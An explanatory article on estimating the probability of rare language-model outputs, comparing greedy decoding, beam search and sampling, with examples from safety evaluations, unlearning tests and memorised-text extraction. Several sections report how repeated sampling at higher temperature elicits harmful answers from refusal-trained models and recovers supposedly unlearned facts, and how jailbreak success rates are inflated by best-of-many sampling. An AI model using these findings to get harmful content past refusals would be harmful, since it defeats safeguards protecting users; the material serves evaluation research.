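# Estimating the probability of rare language model outputs: the limits of beam search and of sampling

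## What is the tail of a language model's output distribution?

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow, and a chatbot's reply is normally one random draw from that distribution. Most draws are alike in the ways that matter to the user. For example, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will refuse them almost every time. The tail of the distribution is the behaviour that the model produces with small but nonzero probability. Developers care about the tail because they test a model on thousands of answers and then serve billions, so behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still reach users.

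The word "tail" can refer to a single improbable text or to an improbable kind of behaviour. The two are very different because of how a model builds its output.

### One token at a time

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vocabulary of Llama 1, an early open-weight model from Meta, has 32,000 of them. At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total of the results to give probabilities that sum to one. The software then draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

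Each draw depends on everything before it, so the probability of a whole output is a product. For a prompt x and an output y made of m tokens,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

Researchers call a model of this form autoregressive. If three successive tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the three-token output has probability 0.09, the product of the three. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can compute this product for a given text in a single pass through the network, without sampling.

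The probability of any single output is usually tiny. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured how widely models spread their probability. Their measure, the branching factor, is the effective number of plausible next tokens, averaged over an output. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct answering science and mathematics questions, it was 1.28, close to the minimum of 1. But over 200 tokens, a branching factor of 1.28 gives 1.28²⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10²¹ effective outputs, so a typical answer has a probability of roughly one in 3 × 10²¹. Models without chat training spread their probability even more widely.

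### From single texts to events

An evaluator rarely cares about one exact wording. The object of interest is an event, the set E of all outputs that count as the behaviour in question, and its probability is the sum over the set:

μ = Σ p(y | x), over all outputs y in E.

Defining the event requires a rule for which outputs belong to it. For copying, the rule can be based on an output's distance from the original text. For harmful advice, it is usually a judge, meaning a classifier or second model that labels each output as harmful or not. Changing the judge or its threshold changes the event and therefore its probability μ.

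A common behaviour can consist entirely of improbable texts. For example, nearly all of a chatbot's answers are polite, but it will almost never produce the same text twice. The probability of a rare behaviour can be spread over almost any number of texts. An event with a probability of one in a million might be a single text with that probability, or it might be 3 × 10¹⁵ texts, each as improbable as the typical answer above. μ is the same in both cases, but a search for the most probable text would find the single text far more easily.

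Memorised passages are the main exception to the rule that single long outputs are improbable. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, prompted Llama 1 13B with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and found three continuations, all exact or nearly exact copies of the novel, with probabilities of 0.1477, 0.1431 and 0.0671. The probability of near-verbatim copying is therefore at least their sum, 0.3579. The full event is still too large to score exhaustively, since more than 10¹² token sequences differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two positions. Most of these sequences add almost nothing to the total, but an evaluator does not know in advance which ones contribute more, so μ generally has to be estimated.

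### Decoding settings change the distribution

The network outputs logits, and the decoding settings determine how the software turns them into text. The distribution depends on both the weights and the settings, so "target model" here means the two together. Suppose the first token of a reply to a dangerous request is "Sorry" with probability 0.90, "I" with 0.08 and "Sure" with 0.02, and the event is a reply that opens with "Sure".

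Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it yields one fixed output for each prompt, here one that starts with "Sorry". Every event then has a probability of either zero or one, whatever probability the network assigns to it.

Beam search builds several outputs at once. At each step it extends every partial output by each possible token, multiplies the partial output's probability by the new token's, and keeps only the B most probable results, where B is the beam width. With B = 1 it is greedy decoding. Finding the single most probable output exactly is intractable, as *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) explains, and beam search is the usual approximation. It suits tasks such as translation, where the input tightly constrains the output. In open-ended writing it tends to repeat itself. With a beam width of 32, for example,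 the older model GPT-2 Large repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Beam search is deterministic and returns a short list of outputs, and it can miss an event entirely if it discards all the partial outputs that could lead to it.

Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax. At T = 1, the software samples from the network's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens and approach greedy decoding as T nears zero. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution. At T = 0.5, the probability of "Sure" drops from 0.02 to about 0.0005 but stays above zero, because temperature rescales probabilities without eliminating any token.

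Truncated decoding eliminates tokens at each step by setting their probabilities to exactly zero and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p because sampling from GPT-2's full distribution produced incoherent text, which they traced to tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens whose combined probability was too high. Truncation has since become a routine default. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), for example, used the recommended settings for the Qwen3 models, which combine a temperature of 0.6 with p = 0.95 and k = 20.

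| Setting | "Sorry" | "I" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| T = 0.5, no truncation | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |
| T = 1, top-p with p = 0.95 | 0.918 | 0.082 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the top-p row, "Sorry" and "I" together exceed the threshold of 0.95, so truncation removes "Sure" and makes the event impossible. "I" becomes slightly more likely, so truncation can also raise an event's probability. An evaluator who measures μ at T = 1 without truncation measures a different quantity from the event's rate in a product that uses top-p.

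*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often top-k and top-p cutoffs would prevent five open models from producing the token a human writer had chosen. Top-k with k = 50 excluded 8.1% of human tokens, top-p with p = 0.9 excluded 8.0%, and top-p with p = 0.95 excluded 3.9%. A single excluded token gives a text a probability of exactly zero. A zero is most plausible for narrow events such as a particular string, because a broad event such as "gives harmful advice" can usually still occur in other wordings.

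Sampling settings also affect measured safety, though not in a simple direction. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) varied the temperature of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model with top-p fixed at 0.9. On one suite of test prompts, the share of unsafe answers was 3.9% at temperature zero, 3.0% at 0.7 and 8.3% at 1.3. It fell to 5.7% at 1.6, but the text had degenerated by then, so the drop doesn't indicate safer behaviour. The sweep covers a single model, so it is weak evidence about others.

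### Rare outputs and rare prompts

A behaviour can be rare because the model seldom produces it when sampled repeatedly on a fixed prompt. This is called output rarity, and μ as defined above measures it. A behaviour can also be rare because few prompts trigger it, even if those prompts trigger it every time, which is called prompt rarity. The overall rate in use is the average of μ over the prompts that users send. That average could be one in a million because every prompt carries a one-in-a-million risk, or because one prompt in a million always triggers the behaviour.

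Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied output rarity in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five chat models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied prompt rarity in isolation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They set the temperature to zero, so that each prompt had exactly one next token, and estimated how often a particular token came out when prompts were drawn at random. Their target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

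In real use, the two kinds of rarity occur together. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocuous paraphrases of each request and estimated μ for every version. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the original wording to 0.19 in the paraphrase with the highest estimate. A typical paraphrase would have a smaller effect, but picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates is unlikely to explain a shift of five orders of magnitude. Even a precise estimate of μ for one prompt can therefore be a poor predictor of the rate when the same request is worded differently.

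Both kinds of rarity are separate from the question of whether a model's tail matches that of natural language. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, found that models underestimate the probability of sequences from the language they learned, most severely for rare sequences.

### What a small probability means at scale

Suppose that a model gives n answers and that each, independently, has probability μ of falling in the event. All n miss it with probability (1 − μ)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one occurrence is

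1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ.

If μ is one in a million and a model gives a million answers a day, the expected number of occurrences per day is nμ = 1, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At one reply per message, the same μ would give about 2,500 occurrences a day. Use has grown since then, and OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

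The formula also works for varied prompts, provided that they arrive independently and μ is the average over them. It fails when prompts share a cause. If thousands of people copy the same prompt from a website, harmful answers will arrive in clusters, and a day with none will be more likely than the formula gives for the same average.

The same arithmetic applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then 10,000 draws for a request will produce at least one false alarm about 63% of the time. Counts of requests with "at least one harmful answer" therefore depend heavily on the judge's accuracy, which is a reason for some caution about the 74.0% above. Estimates of μ are less affected, because the same judge would add only about 0.0001. That error is negligible if the behaviour's true rate is 1%, but it is 100 times the true rate if the behaviour occurs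 once in a million answers.

### Bias, variance and relative error

An estimator is a procedure that computes an estimate μ̂ of μ from samples or search results. Its bias is the average of μ̂ over many repetitions of the whole procedure, minus μ. Its variance is the average squared distance between μ̂ and its own average. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so either can make an estimator inaccurate.

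Absolute error is nearly useless for judging estimates of rare events. If μ is one in a million, a procedure that always returns zero is off by only 0.000001. Its relative error, which is the size of the error divided by μ, is 100%.

An unbiased estimator can still be very inaccurate. Plain sampling draws outputs from the target model and estimates μ as the fraction that are hits, meaning members of the event. The average of this estimate is exactly μ. But with 1,000 draws and μ at one in a million, it is zero in about 999 runs out of 1,000, and in nearly all the others it is 0.001, a thousand times too high. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 32 times μ.

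Relative error is 900% for an estimate ten times too high but only 90% for one ten times too low, although a safety evaluator would usually worry more about the underestimate. Researchers therefore often compare the logarithms of μ̂ and μ, which treats both errors equally. Wu and Hilton scored their methods with r − ln r − 1, where r = μ/μ̂. This penalty is about 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate and 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate.

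More computation does not always reduce both bias and variance. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated tail probabilities for a small story-writing model by running long chains of random edits to its text. Longer chains reduced both bias and variance, whereas additional chains of the same length reduced only the variance, so adding more short chains would make the estimate converge on a wrong number. Beam search is an extreme case, because it gives the same answer on every run and its error is therefore entirely bias. Importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution and corrects each draw with a weight, can be unbiased and still have an enormous variance when the weights are very uneven.

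## What do greedy decoding and beam search leave out?

Greedy decoding and beam search return probable outputs. An event's probability μ is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs in the event, including the improbable ones, so a short list of probable outputs leaves out part of the sum. How much is missing depends heavily on how many outputs the event's probability is spread across.

### Beam search step by step

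The beam is the list of partial outputs that the search keeps. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Start with a single empty output, which has probability 1.
2. Run the network on every partial output in the beam to get the probability of each possible next token.
3. Extend every partial output by every token and multiply the probabilities. With B = 20 and a vocabulary of 32,000, this gives up to 640,000 candidates.
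4. Keep the B most probable candidates and delete the rest for good.
5. Repeat from step 2. An output that has reached its end token stays as it is and competes with the others at its final probability.

One version of beam search, used for translation, stops as soon as the top candidate is complete, because a translator needs only one translation. An evaluator who wants to add up probabilities would let all B candidates finish. The network processes B partial outputs at each step, so the search takes roughly as much computation as drawing B samples.

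Let S be the set of distinct, complete outputs that the search returns. The captured mass within the event is the total probability of the outputs that belong to both S and E. It can never exceed μ, and the proof takes two lines:

μ = Σ p(y | x) over outputs in E and in S + Σ p(y | x) over outputs in E but not in S

≥ Σ p(y | x) over outputs in E and in S, because no probability is negative.

This holds for any search, as long as it counts each output only once and uses the target model's probabilities under that model's own decoding settings. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter et al., 2022) describes the lower bound as a biased estimate with zero variance. Repeating the search therefore doesn't show how large the error is. If the search finds no event outputs, the bound is zero, which holds for every event and so gives no information about μ.

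### Why the captured mass falls short

One cause is the number of possible outputs. Stahlberg and Byrne point out that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most of these texts have negligible probability, but the plausible ones are still too many to list. The answers from Llama-3-70B-Instruct described above had about 3 × 10²¹ effective alternatives at 200 tokens. Twenty outputs, each a million times as probable as the typical answer, would capture less than one part in 10¹⁴ of the total probability. Widening the beam helps only in proportion to the added computation, while the number of effective outputs doubles about every three tokens at that model's branching factor.

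Another cause is that step 4 ranks partial outputs by their probability so far. A judge usually needs a complete output to decide whether it belongs to the event, and by then the search may have deleted every opening that could have led to one that does. As Cooper and colleagues note, an output survives only if it ranks near the top at every length. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, call this "non-admissible heuristic search bias", meaning that the ranking doesn't account for how probable the rest of an output is given its opening.

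The bias matters most for outputs with an unlikely start and a nearly certain continuation. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in models trained to forget certain facts. The first token of a forgotten answer had a low probability, but once it was sampled, the model produced the remaining tokens with high confidence. A beam of 20 keeps the 20 most likely first tokens, however improbable they are, but at the second step, extensions of the dominant opening can displace all the others. Chat training probably makes this worse, because it concentrates probability at the start of an answer. Yang and colleagues found that this training cut the branching factor at the first positions by up to a factor of ten, from 12 to 1.2.

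Near-duplicates also take up much of the beam. Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues observed in *Diverse Beam Search* (2016) that most finished outputs tend to descend from a single highly ranked partial output and differ only in small details. Suppose a refusal has a total probability of 0.9 across all its wordings, and the model picks between two equally likely wordings at each of five places. The 32 resulting versions each have a probability of about 0.028, so they can fill a beam of 20 and exclude a completely different answer with a probability of 0.02.

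Their remedy, diverse beam search, divides the beam into groups and penalises each group for resembling earlier groups. In its simplest form, the penalty applies to tokens that earlier groups chose at the same step. The method gave more varied image captions and translations with little extra computation. An evaluator could use it to get a lower bound on μ, as long as the sum uses the model's own probabilities without the penalties. But the penalty encourages any kind of difference, so it doesn't direct the search towards the event in particular.

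### A worked example

Suppose a model has 1,100 possible answers to a dangerous request. One hundred are refusals with a probability of 0.0099 each, or 0.99 in total. The other 1,000 are harmful answers with a probability of 0.00001 each, so the event "gives a harmful answer" has probability μ = 0.01. Every refusal starts with "Sorry" and every harmful answer with "Sure". From the second token on, no two answers are alike.

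A beam of 20 keeps both openings at the first step, because there are only two. At the second step it has 1,100 candidates, and the top 20 are all refusals. The outputs it finds have a total probability of 20 × 0.0099 = 0.198, and none of them are in the event.

| Beam width | Refusals found | Harmful answers found | Total captured mass | Captured mass within the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0 |
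| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.198 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 101 | 100 | 1 | 0.99001 | 0.00001 |
| 600 | 100 | 500 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 1,100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 |

At width 100, the answers found by the search account for 99% of the model's probability, but none of them is harmful. The first harmful answer appears at width 101, and the search needs a width of 600 to cover half the total probability of harmful answers.

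Plain sampling does much better here, because it can draw a harmful answer even when the refusals rank higher. Each sample has a 1% chance of being harmful, so 300 samples have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of including at least one harmful answer. Even 20 samples, which take about as much computation as the beam of 20, would include one 18% of the time.

If the event's entire probability of 0.01 instead falls on a single harmful answer and the refusals stay the same, a beam of 2 again keeps both openings. At the second step, the harmful answer has probability 0.01 and each refusal has 0.0099, so beam search returns the harmful answer and captures the event's full probability. Greedy decoding still misses this answer, even though it is now the model's most probable one, because "Sorry" has probability 0.99 at the first token and "Sure" has only 0.01.

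The event is equally rare in both versions, so plain sampling needs about 300 draws in both. The versions differ only in how the event's probability is spread across outputs, and this difference reduces the beam width needed to capture half of that probability from 600 to 2. Memorised passages resemble the second version, so beam search can give useful bounds for them.

Boyd and colleagues measured the effect of spread on real models. With GPT-2, they estimated the probability that a given token would first appear exactly four tokens ahead. They restricted the search to outputs where this happened, so no other outputs could take up places in the beam. With a budget on the order of 1,000 network calls, beam search still had a median relative error of 82%, against 13% for importance sampling. They also varied the temperature of a much smaller model, trained on records of mobile app use. Higher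 temperatures flattened the distribution, and beam search's error rose towards 100% while importance sampling's error fell towards zero. The GPT-2 test covered only 100 text histories, but the smaller models showed the same link between spread and error across thousands of queries.

### The most probable output in translation research

Before chatbots were common, machine translation researchers studied the gap between a model's most probable output and its usual behaviour. Most translation systems used beam search to approximate the most probable translation, but nobody knew how often it succeeded until Stahlberg and Byrne built an exact search. Adding a token always lowers an output's probability, so once the search has found one complete translation, it can discard every partial translation that is already less probable.

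Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to find a translation model's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Greedy decoding failed to find that translation for 73.6% of the sentences, and beam search with a beam of 10 failed for 57.7%. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still failed for 53.6%.

The exact search also found that the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, with an end token and no words. The probability of an empty output is that of a single token, whereas the probability of a full sentence is the product of dozens of token probabilities, all below one. The beam must have dropped the empty translation at a step where at least ten partial translations were still more probable. The beam's translations were better as a result, with a beam of 10 scoring 30.3 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap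 with human translations, compared with 2.1 for exact search.

Eikema and Aziz argued that translation models seemed badly flawed mainly because people judged each distribution by its most probable translation, a problem they called the inadequacy of the mode. They drew 1,000 samples for each sentence from systems translating between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. On text similar to the training data, the distinct translations in these samples covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. On unfamiliar text in the Nepali and Sinhala pairs, they covered less than 1%.

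The beam search output was often a rare event itself. For the Nepali and Sinhala pairs on unfamiliar text, it appeared among the 1,000 samples for only 4.8% to 8.4% of sentences. Empty translations were also rare. For sentences where they appeared at all, they made up about 1.2 of the 1,000 samples on average. Random samples matched human translations better than beam outputs did in length, and usually in word choice and word order. A later thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), agrees that criticising a model requires looking at its whole distribution, but puts more weight on what causes bad modes and on whether searches for probable outputs can still be useful.

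These systems are old and small, and today's chat models concentrate their probability on far fewer outputs, so the percentages won't apply to them. The same arithmetic still applies, though, so when outputs are long enough, even the most probable one can have a tiny probability and be unlike nearly everything the model produces.

### Greedy decoding against 10,000 samples

Safety tests often use a single answer per request, commonly from greedy decoding. The experiment by Angell and colleagues introduced above used 313 harmful requests and shows how much a single answer can miss. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

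| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, greedy decoding found one request out of 313, and repeated sampling found 56. Some of these could be false positives from the judge.

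The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding. With 100 samples per request, on a subset of 100 requests, Llama gave harmful answers to 11% of requests and Qwen to 17%. Beyond 1,000 samples the order reversed, and at 10,000 Llama was ten percentage points worse. The other three models rank the same in both columns, so greedy decoding ranked the models fairly well, but it was a very poor measure of how many requests could produce harm.

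The two columns differ in both decoding method and number of attempts, and the number of attempts probably matters more. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Comparison requires valid measurement* by giving 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding settings and drawing 49 answers per prompt under each setting. The success rate of a single answer stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with higher temperature and looser truncation. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many prompts, but they raised its probability on others from almost zero to a small value, and 49 tries were often enough to produce a success on those.

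A greedy test measures the right thing if the product also decodes greedily. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends temperature zero for safety-critical uses because it gives the most stable behaviour. Even at that setting, models flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8%, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1. Real systems evidently don't always produce the same greedy output for a given prompt, though in theory they should.

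### Why a share of requests is not a rate

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer, not the share of answers that were harmful, so harmful answers could still have been rare. The expected share of requests with at least one hit in K samples is the average of 1 − (1 − μ)ᴷ over the requests, which depends on K as well as on the model. At K = 10,000, requests with μ = 0.001 and μ = 0.5 are both almost certain to count, and they count equally.

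This can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose model A has μ = 0.05 on 10% of requests, model B has μ = 0.001 on 80% of requests, and both have μ = 0 on the rest. After 10,000 samples per request, B has given a harmful answer to about 80% of requests and A to only 10%. But if users send each request once, A gives a harmful answer 0.5% of the time and B only 0.08% of the time. The crossover between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B could have a similar explanation, with Llama's risk spread thinly over more requests.

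Published comparisons have mixed the two quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for an established rival. The new attack counted as successful if the best of 392 sampled answers was harmful, while the rival got one answer per prompt. With 392 tries, a prompt with a 1% chance per answer succeeds 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 prompts from a survey of jailbreaks and sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at temperature 2. They found that 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once, close to the 88% that the survey reported for its best jailbreak, although with a different judge. This shows how far repetition alone can raise the success rate, but the 83% isn't a measure of danger, because many of the prompts were harmless, such as a question about how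 adult websites sell subscriptions.

Their analysis is also a reason for caution about the reversal between Llama and Qwen, because a judge may err more often on one model's answers than on another's. In their example, two systems each succeed on exactly half of the prompts and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. With 10,000 answers per request, a small difference in false alarms between Llama and Qwen could produce much of a ten-point gap.

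### Unlearning that greedy tests overrate

Some of the clearest evidence against greedy evaluation comes from unlearning, further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or copyrighted text. Developers typically test it by asking about the removed material and checking the greedy answer. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeated such tests with sampling. They tested, among other models, a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword that answered the question.

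Under greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten the books, but sampling produced correct answers to questions about them. For each question, the team computed a high-confidence upper bound on the probability of a leak. The bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The actual probability for those questions may be below 10%, because the bound includes a margin for the limited number of samples.

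Their other experiments show that greedy decoding can miss the variation among sampled answers, and sometimes their average too. On TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, they scored how closely each answer overlapped with the correct one. Pairs of unlearning methods with identical greedy scores on a question had very different score distributions over 1,024 samples. For two of the methods, the average sample score matched the greedy score, so greedy decoding missed only the variation around that average. On requests for harmful content, sampled answers from all three models tested were more toxic on average than the greedy answer.

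Reisizadeh and colleagues extended the comparison to three unlearning benchmarks. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. It rose sharply with k for almost all the unlearning methods, but the methods ranked mostly as they had under greedy decoding. This fits the results for the five chat models, where greedy decoding also gave mostly the right ranking but inaccurate values.

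One example shows why a single hit among many samples is weak evidence that a model remembers something. The question was which number would replace 666 on a Polish bus route to the town of Hel, and the answer was 669. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant greedy answers, but each produced 669 at least once in 64 samples. So did a comparison model retrained without the source text, which could only have guessed it. It is more useful to compare how often an unlearned model gives the answer with how often a model that never saw the text does, which requires estimating μ for both.

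## When does beam search give a useful lower bound?

Beam search captures most of an event's probability when a few outputs account for that probability and each of them ranks near the top at every step. Text memorised from the training data often meets both conditions. Evaluators have reason to measure how often a model reproduces such text, because a model that does so once in a hundred answers can expose private information or infringe copyright.

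### Measuring memorised text

To test for memorisation, evaluators usually give the model the prefix of a training passage, decode greedily and check whether the output exactly matches the true continuation. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025) showed in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that this test greatly undercounts memorisation, because greedy decoding can miss a continuation that the model often produces when sampled. They proposed computing the continuation's probability instead.

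The passage from *The Great Gatsby* described earlier shows how the undercount arises. About one sample in seven would reproduce the novel's exact wording, but greedy decoding returned a slightly more probable version that differs by one token. The usual test would therefore record no memorisation.

The greedy version is also a copy for most practical purposes, but an exact-match test doesn't count it. Cooper and colleagues therefore chose near-verbatim copying as their event, which includes every continuation within a fixed edit distance of the original. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. They allowed up to five edits in a continuation of 50 tokens. The Hamming distance is simpler and counts the positions where the tokens differ, but one extra token shifts everything after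 it, so matching text can be counted as different. One of the *Gatsby* continuations is two edits away from the original but differs at 22 of 32 positions.

### Top-k constrained beam search

To add up the probability of these variants, Cooper and colleagues adapted beam search to a target model that samples with top-k at k = 40. Their method, top-k constrained beam search, works as follows:

1. For each partial output, keep the 40 most probable next tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to one, exactly as the sampler does.
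2. Keep the 20 most probable partial outputs and delete the rest, as in ordinary beam search.
3. At the last token, skip the deletion and return all 20 × 40 = 800 candidates. The search has already scored them, so they cost nothing extra.
4. Add up the probabilities of the candidates within five edits of the original.

The result is the captured mass within the event, so it is a lower bound on μ. For the *Gatsby* passage, the bound is 0.7155, five times the probability of the exact wording. If only one edit is allowed, the bound is 0.4681. Near-duplicates waste places in the beam when the event is something else, but they are useful here because the event consists of them.

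The search can also drop partial outputs that can't qualify. With Hamming distance, it counts mismatches and drops a partial output at the sixth, because later tokens can't undo a mismatch. With Levenshtein distance, a later insertion or deletion can realign the two texts, so the search compares each partial output with several prefixes of the original, some slightly shorter than the output and some slightly longer. If even the closest prefix is more than five edits away, the search drops the output, because no ending can bring it within the limit.

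This pruning adds no network calls, and it often tightens the bound because it frees places in the beam for outputs that can still qualify. If no candidates remain, the search stops early, so testing passages that the model hasn't memorised takes little compute. However, the evaluator must choose the distance measure and the limit before a pruned search, whereas they can filter the results of an unpruned search afterwards with any measure. Pruning also requires a rule that applies to unfinished text, so it doesn't work with a judge that needs the whole answer before deciding whether it is harmful.

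### Why memorised text stays in the beam

A lower bound can be correct and still be close to zero, so Cooper and colleagues used a counting argument to explain why theirs should capture a substantial share of μ. They counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.001. For a single 50-token output to reach that level, its token probabilities must have a geometric mean of at least

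0.001^(1/50) ≈ 0.87.

A 50-token output with a probability of at least 0.001 can contain only a few improbable tokens. Three tokens with a probability of 0.1 each bring the product down to 0.001 even if the other 47 are certain. At most nine tokens can have a probability of 0.5 or less, because 0.5¹⁰ is below 0.001. Each of the other 41 or more tokens has a probability above 0.5, so it must be the model's top choice at its step. A token ranked eleventh or lower has a probability of at most 1/11, so the output can contain no more than two of those.

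Any such output stays near the top of the ranking at nearly every step, and this is the part of the ranking that beam search explores. Ordinary text seldom stays so close to the top. The branching factor of 1.28 that Yang and colleagues measured for a chat model corresponds to a probability of about 0.78 per token, or roughly 4 × 10⁻⁶ over 50 tokens. The argument is weaker for rarer outputs, because a 50-token output with a probability of one in a million needs an average of only 0.76 per token.

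The counting argument makes survival likely but doesn't prove it, because an output can rank high at each step and still lose its place to 20 more probable ones. Cooper and colleagues also proved that a beam of width B never deletes a partial output with a probability above 1/(B + 1). Deleting it would require B other partial outputs that are at least as probable, and the B + 1 probabilities would then add up to more than 1, which is impossible. A partial output is at least as probable as any finished output that grows from it, so the guarantee covers every finished output with a probability above 1/(B + 1).

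A beam width of 20 guarantees that a continuation survives only if its probability is above about 0.048. Most of the extractable passages had no single continuation that probable, so the case for their survival depends on the counting argument and the experiments. Guaranteeing survival at a probability of 0.001 would take a beam width of 1,000.

### Cost and results

Cooper and colleagues compared costs by counting the tokens that the network processes for a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation.

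| Method | Tokens processed | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99 | One continuation |
| Constrained beam search, width 20 | 1,030 | Up to 800 continuations with exact probabilities |
| 3,000 plain samples | 147,050 | A 95% chance of at least one hit if μ = 0.001 |
| 100,000 plain samples | 4,900,050 | A standard error of about 10% of μ if μ = 0.001 |

The search takes as much compute as drawing 20 samples, far less than drawing 100,000. But the 100,000 samples give an unbiased estimate of known precision, while the search gives only a lower bound, which may be below the true probability by an unknown amount.

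For one *Gatsby* passage and the model Llama 2 7B, Cooper and colleagues compared the bound from beam search with a sampled estimate. The bound was about 0.01, which was 89.4% of the average estimate from three runs of 10,000 samples each. Those runs would have contained about 340 hits in total, so the sampled estimate has an error of around 5%, and the true share could plausibly be between 80% and 100%. This is a good result for a search that takes as much compute as 20 samples, but one passage can't show how tight the bound is elsewhere.

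The larger experiments counted how many passages each method identified as memorised. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 10,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles in that data.

| Method | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Constrained beam search, probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

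The usual test, greedy decoding with an exact match, found 61 passages, and the search for near-verbatim copies found 257. The counts differ partly because greedy decoding counts a passage only if the copy is the model's default output, while the search also counts passages that the model would reproduce once in a thousand tries. As a control, the team ran the same tests on 5,000 sequences from Wikipedia text that postdates the training data. The rates stayed near zero, so the matches are unlikely to be text that any good model could have predicted.

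Allowing edits mattered even more for *The Great Gatsby*. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 sequences from the novel reached a probability of 0.001 only when close variants counted. For 1,289 of them, the exact wording had a probability of zero because top-k removed at least one of its tokens. In one case, the model put a space after the dash in "money—that", and near-verbatim copying had a probability of at least 0.777. The number of extractable sequences rose from 240 for the 7B model to 4,324 for the 70B model. These sequences overlap heavily, so the counts overstate how many separate passages the models memorised.

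### Growing the beam to cover a share of the probability

Near-verbatim copying suits beam search because the evaluator knows the target text. Boyd and colleagues developed methods for a broader class of events that can be expressed as lists of allowed tokens at each step. For example, if the event is "the word *fire* first appears at the fourth token", every token except *fire* is allowed at the first three steps, and only *fire* is allowed at the fourth. More complicated events, such as one word appearing before another, can be split into several events of this kind.

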